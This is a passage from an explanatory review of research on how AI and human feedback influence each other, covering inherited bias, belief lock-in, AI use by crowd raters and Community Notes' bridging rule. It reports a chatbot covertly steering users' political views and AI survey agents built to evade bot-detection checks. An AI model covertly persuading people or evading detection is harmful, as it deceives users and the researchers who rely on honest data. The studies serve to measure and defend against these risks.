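In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots on a screen were travelling to the right. They worked with three programs in turn. One was always correct, one gave estimates about 25 points too high, and one was right on average but made large random errors. The accurate program reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The biased program increased their overestimate from 0.6 points when working alone to 2.7 points. The noisy program had no clear effect on their bias.

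Both effects grew with practice. In follow-up tests with 50 people each, five rounds with the accurate program reduced the average error by 3.6 points, while five rounds with the biased one produced an average bias of 5.0 points. People thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, but the measured influence was the same. People may therefore not realize that they have picked up an AI's bias.

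Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. After seeing these pictures, participants chose a white man as the most likely financial manager in 38% of trials, up from 32% before. A comparison group that saw abstract patterns showed no such rise.

The study did not test how long these biases last, and it did not train a second AI on the new people's answers. Its figures suggest that whether the bias keeps growing depends on how much the AI amplifies it and how much of the AI's bias people pick up. The AI turned a bias of 3.1 points into one of 15.3, about five times as large. The new people picked up an average of 6.3 points, about 40% of the AI's bias, so the bias doubled in one round. If they had picked up less than a fifth of the AI's bias, it would have shrunk.

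### How strongly does a chatbot move people?

People may resist an AI more when they already have an opinion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 registered voters in three US states a purpose-built chatbot to use for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

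Eight weeks of this moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). On a three-question scale, the shift was 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved support by 21 percentage points, or 0.36 standard deviations on the three-question scale.

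The covert version had few opportunities to argue about basic income, which it raised in only about 3.4% of conversations. Forty percent of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added features to the site to encourage conversations about economics. When it did raise the subject, it wrote a median of 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Adjusting for users who never encountered the argument raises the estimated effect to 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

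Fading may explain some of the remaining difference, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards. Among people who had an opening for the covert argument within a day of the final survey, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations. But the researchers made this comparison after the fact, and these people may have differed from the rest.

The study could overstate or understate the risk of covert persuasion. The researchers paid people to use the chatbot and chose a subject on which few Americans have firm views, both of which should make persuasion easier. But they told the chatbot to be restrained and did not train it to persuade. Even so, users of the covert version rated it slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

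Open persuasion by AI can be effective. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

Asking a chatbot whether antibiotics cure colds differs from both of these situations. The user wants to know, and the whole answer addresses the question, so it could easily have more influence than a covert aside about basic income. But the answer isn't meant to change the user's mind, and most people will never ask the question. These studies also measured opinions, not ratings, so they don't show whether people who adopt a chatbot's view then give higher ratings to answers that repeat it.

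### Looking for the loop in real conversations

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that a loop between chatbots and their users could permanently fix false beliefs in a population. In their mathematical model, people keep receiving new evidence, but they also treat the AI's belief as independent evidence. The AI learned that belief partly from them, so some of the same evidence is counted again in each exchange.

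The outcome depends on how much the AI trusts each person and how much each person trusts the AI. A trust of 1 means taking the other side's stated certainty at face value, and a trust of 0.1 means giving it a tenth of that weight. Beliefs lock in if

number of people × AI's trust in a person × person's trust in the AI > 1

With 100 people and a trust of 0.2 on both sides, the product is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, so the weight of the repeated evidence roughly quadruples every two rounds. New evidence arrives only at a steady rate, so it soon has almost no effect. But in the averaging models, a steady supply of evidence prevents a permanent error.

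The theorem treats any belief other than the exact truth as false, so it is less alarming than it sounds. The early observations of 100 people could average out very close to the truth, and the population would then lock in a nearly correct belief. Qiu and colleagues also point out that people may trust a source less when it summarises a larger crowd, which would make the condition harder to meet.

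They then looked for signs of the loop in about 838,000 WildChat conversations between 167,000 users and ChatGPT models over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured their variety by how widely they were spread across the tree. Their main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion. If chatbots feed people's own ideas back to them, this variety should decline faster after each switch to a model trained on more recent human data.

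The results were mixed. Over the whole period, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three model switches that the researchers could study, though other measures were less consistent for one of them. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for differences between users and changes in their use over time. Model switches were associated with less variety in all six versions of this analysis, but the result was statistically significant in only two, which did not include the main version.

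Even a clear drop in variety would not show that a feedback loop caused it. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why variety fell and could not rule out every other explanation. A new model might reduce variety because it is better at some tasks or answers in ways that prompt different follow-up questions, even if it learned nothing from users whose beliefs an earlier model had changed. The analysis also measured what people wrote about, not what they believed or whether they were right. The researchers suggest that AI companies run randomised experiments, since these companies control which model each user receives.

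### Simulations without people

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 AI agents running GPT-4.1-Nano, a small model. Each agent held a view on a contested question from an internet forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, another copy of the model summarised all the agents' views and presented the summary as expert opinion, and the agents updated their views. On all four questions, the agents' views converged near one end of the scale.

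The researchers had told the agents how much to trust the expert, so the simulation shows the possible effects of such trust but not whether people have it. Such instructions can largely determine the result. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) found that agents told to be credulous accepted even an implausible weather forecast once a single peer endorsed it, while agents told to be sceptical never accepted it. In networks of 30 agents with a less extreme personality, a belief that everyone had accepted survived after the researchers removed the permanent believers who had helped spread it.

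The choice of model also affects how far AI agents agree. In Savcisens, Dies and colleagues' *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026), 48 agents judged medical claims after seeing a summary of their neighbours' views. Giving the agents different professional titles barely changed how far the group agreed, but using models with different specialist training changed it a lot. These results are relevant to systems in which AI agents consult each other, but they are not evidence about how people change their minds.

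### When each side knows something the other does not

People and AI can also correct each other. In *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI* (Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2025), 69 people each worked with an AI to sort ten images of notched circles into three categories. The person saw each circle's size, brightness and notch angle but not its colour, and the AI received only its colour and brightness. Neither could sort the circles accurately alone.

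The partners took turns proposing a name (A, B or C) for a circle, and whoever wasn't proposing accepted or rejected it. One version of the AI judged each proposal against its own evidence. It always accepted a name that fitted its view of the circle at least as well as the name it was currently using. If the proposed name fitted only half as well, it accepted half the time. A second version accepted every proposal, and a third rejected them all.

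After 200 turns, the researchers scored how closely each partner's names matched those a statistical model would choose if it had both sets of observations, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

| The AI's rule | AI's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh each proposal | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Accept everything | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Reject everything | 0.47 | 0.65 |

The AI clearly did better when it learned from its partner than when it rejected everything. But it did not do significantly better when it weighed the evidence than when it accepted every name, and the people's scores did not differ significantly either. The experiment therefore shows that an AI can gain from a person's information, but it is much weaker evidence that the person gains too.

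The main difference from the face experiment is that this AI had useful information of its own. The face classifier's only evidence about the right answers came from people's responses, so it could not detect their bias.

Research on mutual learning is still too scattered to show how often it helps. Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, list 77 reports published before January 2024, many of them about robots that learn to do physical tasks with people. Both sides adapted in about 84% of the studies they reviewed, but they had searched for studies of mutual adaptation. Several studies had ten or fewer participants, and the review does not pool their results to estimate how much anyone improved.

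### When an AI writes the human feedback

An AI can also influence human feedback without changing anybody's mind, if people use it to do the work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise research abstracts. They estimated that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on their keystrokes and the style of their summaries.

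A follow-up later that year, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), estimated the rate of AI use at about 30% when workers had no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this rate by about half. The summaries written with AI were good but resembled each other.

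In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI that could complete a whole survey by itself. It adopted a consistent persona, remembered its earlier answers and made plausible typing mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch bots and careless people. This shows that AI respondents can evade common checks, but not how many survey respondents are AI.

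Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) give a newer estimate in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They chose five tests that people seldom fail, such as instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. Among people who took the survey in person, 2.4% failed at least one test. On seven online platforms, the rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk. An agent built with full knowledge of the tests escaped detection, but it cost $6.23 to run for a survey that paid $1.

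Some of the people who failed may have broken the rules in other ways, such as pasting in text they had looked up. The tests may also miss people who use AI to improve their own answers, which could be common. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) describes a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question, although this does not prove that they used AI.

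Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) think the alarm is premature. They argue that Westwood and others overstate the problem and treat different risks as the same. One member of Rothschild's team works for Prolific, and another used to advise it. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes evidence that many apparent bots were people abroad who spoke little English and filled in surveys for money.

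None of these studies measured how often paid raters use AI to compare chatbot answers. Companies may supervise raters more closely than survey platforms supervise participants. But asking a chatbot which of two answers is better takes even less effort than having it write a summary.

If raters do this, the feedback can get worse even when each judgement looks sound. Suppose 25 raters each pick the better answer 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Their majority choice is right more than 99.9% of the time. If they all instead submit the choice of the same AI, which is right 90% of the time, each rater becomes more accurate, but the majority is right only 90% of the time because they all make the same mistakes. The copied judgements would also look more reliable, because any two raters would agree on every comparison instead of 68% of them.

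Damage can occur even if only some raters copy the AI. If 30% of them do, then whenever the AI is wrong, 44% of all raters pick the worse answer: the 30% who copy, plus the fifth of the rest who err on their own. The better answer's lead in reward then falls from about 1.4 to 0.24. If the AI that raters consult also resembles the policy being trained, it may approve the policy's mistakes, and the developer would record that approval as human feedback.

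## Can a system learn only from what opposed groups both approve?

Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from people who usually disagree. A hundred people who share politics, or consult the same chatbot, can easily share a mistake. Community Notes, on X (formerly Twitter), builds on this idea. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, other volunteers rate the notes, and X shows a note to everyone only if people on both sides of a political divide find it helpful. AI models have also written notes since September 2025, and the company behind X has trained one of them on the volunteers' judgements.

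### Separating helpfulness from partisanship

A volunteer rates a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The bridging rule, which dates from *Birdwatch* (2022) and the programme of that name, predicts each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = constant + volunteer's leniency + note's general helpfulness + (volunteer's position × note's position)

The constant, about 0.17, reflects how readily volunteers call notes helpful overall. The system finds the values that best predict all the ratings together, without asking volunteers about their politics. The learned positions run roughly from left (negative) to right (positive). When a left-leaning volunteer likes a left-leaning note, the product of their positions explains the rating, so the rating raises the note's general helpfulness only a little. X shows a note if its general helpfulness is at least 0.40, its position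 is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes further checks.

For example, suppose every left-wing volunteer has a position of −1, every right-wing volunteer has a position of 1, and all have a leniency of 0.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing ratings | 90 helpful, 0 not | 16 helpful, 4 not |
| Right-wing ratings | 0 helpful, 10 not | 16 helpful, 4 not |
| Share helpful | 90% | 80% |
| General helpfulness | 0.33 | 0.63 |
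| Position | −0.5 | 0 |

The left's average rating of Note A is 0.83 above the constant, and the right's is 0.17 below it. General helpfulness is the midpoint of these two differences, so another thousand left-wing votes would not raise it. Note B passes with about a third as many helpful votes as Note A received. A reward model trained on the pooled ratings would score Note A higher.

The real system also penalises large values, five times as heavily for general helpfulness as for positions. This matters most when only one side has rated a note, because the ratings then can't show whether the note is helpful or merely partisan. If only the left had rated Note A, five sixths of its support would count as partisanship under these penalties, and its general helpfulness would be about 0.14.

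Laprevotte (2026) shows in *Needs More Ratings* that the penalty on general helpfulness works like nine extra ratings that pull every note's score towards zero. The penalty lowers Note B's score to 0.51. Even a note that every volunteer in this example called helpful would need nine ratings to reach 0.40. This stops notes from passing by luck, but it also means that a helpful rating can lower a note's score. If a note stands at 0.401 after 20 ratings and a volunteer with a leniency of 0.5 calls it helpful, its score falls to 0.399, because a helpful rating from someone that lenient counts for less than the 0.40 threshold.

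### Training an AI on agreement across the divide

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, a group that includes X staff, proposed letting AI write notes while people alone decide which ones X shows. They also proposed using the ratings to train the AI, which they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different types of volunteers would rate a draft, and the system would calculate the draft's general helpfulness from those predictions. That score, instead of average approval, would be the reward. (*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for training on citations, which need not come from opposed groups.)

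Li and colleagues warn that an AI could learn to write persuasive but false notes, human writers could lose interest, notes could converge on one bland style, and volunteers could have too many notes to rate. To limit these risks, they suggest rewarding novel approaches as well as high scores, filtering out near-duplicates, and checking that each account belongs to a different person. They also suggest having one AI attack a note and another defend it, so that volunteers can judge more than how well it reads.

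X's own AI writer now does something similar. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the Community Writer, which includes a version of Grok trained on what volunteers had found helpful. Another customised model rejects drafts that volunteers seem unlikely to approve. The system can also delete a note after as few as three ratings if the note looks likely to fail. The paper describes the training too generally to show how closely it follows the proposal. X forbids using its content to train foundation models, so outside developers can't freely repeat the experiment with their own chatbots.

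### How AI notes compare with human notes

AI writers' share of notes grew quickly. Columbia Journalism Review reported early on that eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10% of the notes visible each day. The news site Indicator reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of them in the first three weeks of May 2026. In June, the Community Writer alone wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed, while using only 22% of volunteers' ratings. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of helpful notes, by people and AI together, rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived.

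Three studies compared how often notes passed the bridging rule. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (R Street Institute) covered seven months of public data, including 31,464 AI notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covered February to early May 2026. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

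| Comparison | AI notes passing | Human notes passing |
|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute, all posts | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues, all posts | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Li and Bakker, same posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |

The choice of posts may explain much of the AI writers' advantage in the first two rows. AI writers receive posts that users have already flagged as misleading, while people can write about any post. Human notes on the posts that Li and Bakker's AI had written about passed twice as often as human notes in general.

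However, their AI was at a disadvantage because it had to wait for users to flag a post. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first, and they collected a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes. When the researchers recalculated the scores using only volunteers who had rated every note on a post, AI notes scored slightly higher on average (0.21, compared with 0.18 for human notes). The difference in how many passed was too small to distinguish from chance.

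The AI's notes were acceptable to both sides, but most of their advantage over human notes came from centrist and left-leaning volunteers. On the scale from 0 to 1, centrist volunteers rated the AI's notes about 0.10 higher than human notes and left-leaning volunteers did almost the same, but right-leaning volunteers rated them only about 0.01 higher.

These studies measured whether people approved of notes, which doesn't establish that the notes were true. Volunteers who criticised a note called it incorrect about as often when Li and Bakker's AI had written it (24.0%) as when a person had (22.6%). The AI also cited sources with better ratings for factual reporting. Its clearest weakness was correcting posts that needed no correction, such as jokes. Volunteers called the note unnecessary in 37% of critical ratings of AI notes, compared with 26% for human notes. R Street Institute found the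 same weakness across AI writers.

R Street Institute reports that AI notes received a verdict a median of 6.0 hours after they were written, compared with 6.3 hours for human notes, a difference that could be chance. But the Community Writer often starts sooner. On posts where it and another writer both proposed notes, it wrote the first surviving note 60% of the time.

It is hard to tell how much training on volunteers' judgements contributed to any of this, because the Community Writer also selects promising posts, filters its drafts and deletes failing notes. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that they made only limited comparisons of writing techniques. Keith Coleman, who runs the programme at X, told Indicator that the growing number of AI notes on the site shows people value them. But that number also depends on how many notes AI writers submit and which posts they choose.

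### Helpful notes that X shows late or never

The bridging rule withholds most notes. Laprevotte reports that X shows about 9% of them, on average 26 hours after the post appeared, when most of its eventual viewers have already seen it. But reposts fell by 46% after X attached a note, according to research by Slaughter and colleagues cited by Miller and colleagues.

Many of the notes may be withheld only because they have too few ratings. Among 529,847 waiting notes that had passed the main rule's other checks, Laprevotte estimates that a third would reach the threshold if they received more ratings like the ones they already had. Most would probably never get them, since 69% of the older notes in this group received no further ratings from eligible volunteers after three days.

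Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when its support is at least as strong as that of several notes X has already published, judged on eight measures that include support, opposition and the number of ratings from each side. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule published 75% of the notes X had published, plus 35,945 others. When both rules published a note, the proposed rule did so a median of 0.9 hours earlier. Volunteers whom X had asked for ratings judged the additional notes about as helpful as those that only X's rule had published. But a rule based on precedent can repeat X's past mistakes, and a replay can't show how people would respond to the additional notes.

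Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, tested the rule on simulated notes whose true helpfulness they knew. Even when all volunteers were honest, the rule usually withheld more than 40% of the helpful notes. In a smaller test where every volunteer rated every note, it withheld only 1.3%. The tests differed in other ways, but missing ratings probably explain much of the failure.

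### Agreement that is wrong or faked

The bridging rule removes errors that divide the two sides, but not errors they share. If 80% of volunteers on both the left and the right believed a note saying that antibiotics cure colds, it would score as well as Note B. The rule can also withhold an accurate note because one side dislikes it. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues, who found 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. That is reassuring about a subject with good public sources, but the study appeared before any AI had learned to write notes that volunteers would approve.

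A hostile minority can also block helpful notes. In Truong and colleagues' simulations, once about 20% of volunteers marked down every helpful note from one side, the rule withheld all of those notes but treated the others almost normally. If volunteers were polarised or rated mainly one side's notes, as few as 5% could block 90% of the targeted notes. The simulated system removed volunteers who often disagreed with its final decisions, but a large enough hostile group changed those decisions, so its members no longer stood out. The simulation left out some of X's other protections and assumed hostile volunteers behaved consistently, so these percentages don't directly apply to the live site.

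A coordinated group could also create false agreement by pretending to hold opposing views, because the system infers a volunteer's position from past ratings. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) simulated this attack on a copy of X's data. Of the notes with scores below the median, 7.0% could be lifted over the threshold with fewer than ten added ratings if the false accounts took positions that the researchers had reached in a simulation. The figure was 10.7% with the wider range of positions found among real volunteers. None of the notes that already scored low enough to count as unhelpful could be lifted over the threshold. A limit on ratings per account would not stop the attack, because each account needs to rate the chosen note only once.

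The simulation tested only the central formula, without X's checks for accounts that often rate the same notes, and assumed that no honest volunteers would respond once the note appeared. Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, helped X add a defence that recalculates each note's score using only ratings X asked volunteers to give, and blocks the note if the two scores differ too much. If X asked a random 1% of volunteers about each note, attackers would need about 100 times as many accounts.

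*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) points out that, after accounting for ideology, the formula gives every volunteer equal influence over its estimate of a note's quality. The paper proposes allowing for differences in how well volunteers judge notes, partly to resist manipulation. This could reduce the influence of careless volunteers, but like other trust scores based on past ratings, it might also give more influence to an attacker who rates honestly at first.

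AI could also weaken the rule without any hostile users. If volunteers on both sides ask the same chatbot whether a note is right, they will share its mistakes, as paid raters who copy an AI would. The rule will then count those mistakes as agreement between the two sides. The risk is greater if the same AI wrote the note. None of these studies measured how many volunteers rely on AI when they rate.

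There is also no clear evidence that AI has driven human writers away. Indicator reported that the number of monthly active authors fell 8.4% in 2025, but AI writers arrived only in September of that year. R Street Institute found that human output stayed fairly stable, at 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month, while AI output grew. In June 2026, 30% of posts with a helpful note had no AI note, so human writers were still covering posts that AI writers missed.

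### What carries over to chatbots?

Community Notes can compare opposing views because many people rate the same note. In the data Truong and colleagues used, 1.15 million volunteers had given 133 million ratings to 1.87 million notes, an average of 71 per note and 115 per volunteer. A chatbot usually writes a new answer for one person, who seldom rates it. Only about one in a thousand Meta AI messages received a heart. With so few ratings, a developer can't tell whether people with different views would approve the same answer, and has little evidence of each user's views.

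X's Collaborative Notes work more like a chatbot. An AI writes a draft, volunteers rate it and suggest changes, and the AI may then write a new version. De and colleagues studied 19,146 versions and found that later ones scored higher on average. Some of this rise could be chance, because the system replaces low-scoring drafts more readily, and the version after a draft that scored low by bad luck will tend to score higher. Despite the rise, only 1.8% of versions passed the bridging rule.

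Lack of ratings was a major problem. Collaborative Notes attracted a median of five raters across all versions of a note, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human ones. Only 41% of those who rated the first version returned to rate the second. The raters were also unusually polarised and active, having given an average of 936 ratings each, compared with 252 for people rating other notes. A chatbot that learned from volunteers' feedback could likewise end up learning mainly from a small, committed group.

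A developer could instead pay a politically varied panel to rate the same answers. Rating one answer to each of the 31,000 prompts in InstructGPT's last training stage ten times would take 310,000 judgements, only about a third more than the 233,319 comparisons in Community Alignment. A reward model could then predict how each side would rate new answers, as Li and colleagues propose. But the policy could learn to exploit errors in those predictions, as it can with any reward model. On X, people still vote on each note before the public sees it, whereas a chatbot's user receives the answer before anyone else can reject it.

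The political divide is also the wrong one for many questions. People disagree about an answer's length, tone or religious content for reasons that left-right politics may not capture. Grouping people in more ways could help, but Selvam and colleagues warn that the system might then seek agreement between people who differ only in their taste for humour or writing style. On medical questions, doctors' judgement matters more than agreement between political camps, just as the local aggregators did better by learning from the informed group.

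X can also leave a post without a note when the two sides disagree, but a chatbot normally has to answer. A developer could still apply the bridging rule to training by changing the model only when both sides approve the change. That would suit disputed public questions, where a change that pleases only one side could do harm. It would suit personal requests much less well, because a person who wants a blunt answer should be able to get one even if other people prefer a gentler style.

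The rule protects people in either of the opposed groups, even if they are outnumbered, but it doesn't protect a smaller group whose members are spread across both. Patients with a rare disease, for example, may be split evenly between left and right. If most people on both sides approve an answer that gives the wrong dose, the patients' objections would barely lower its score.
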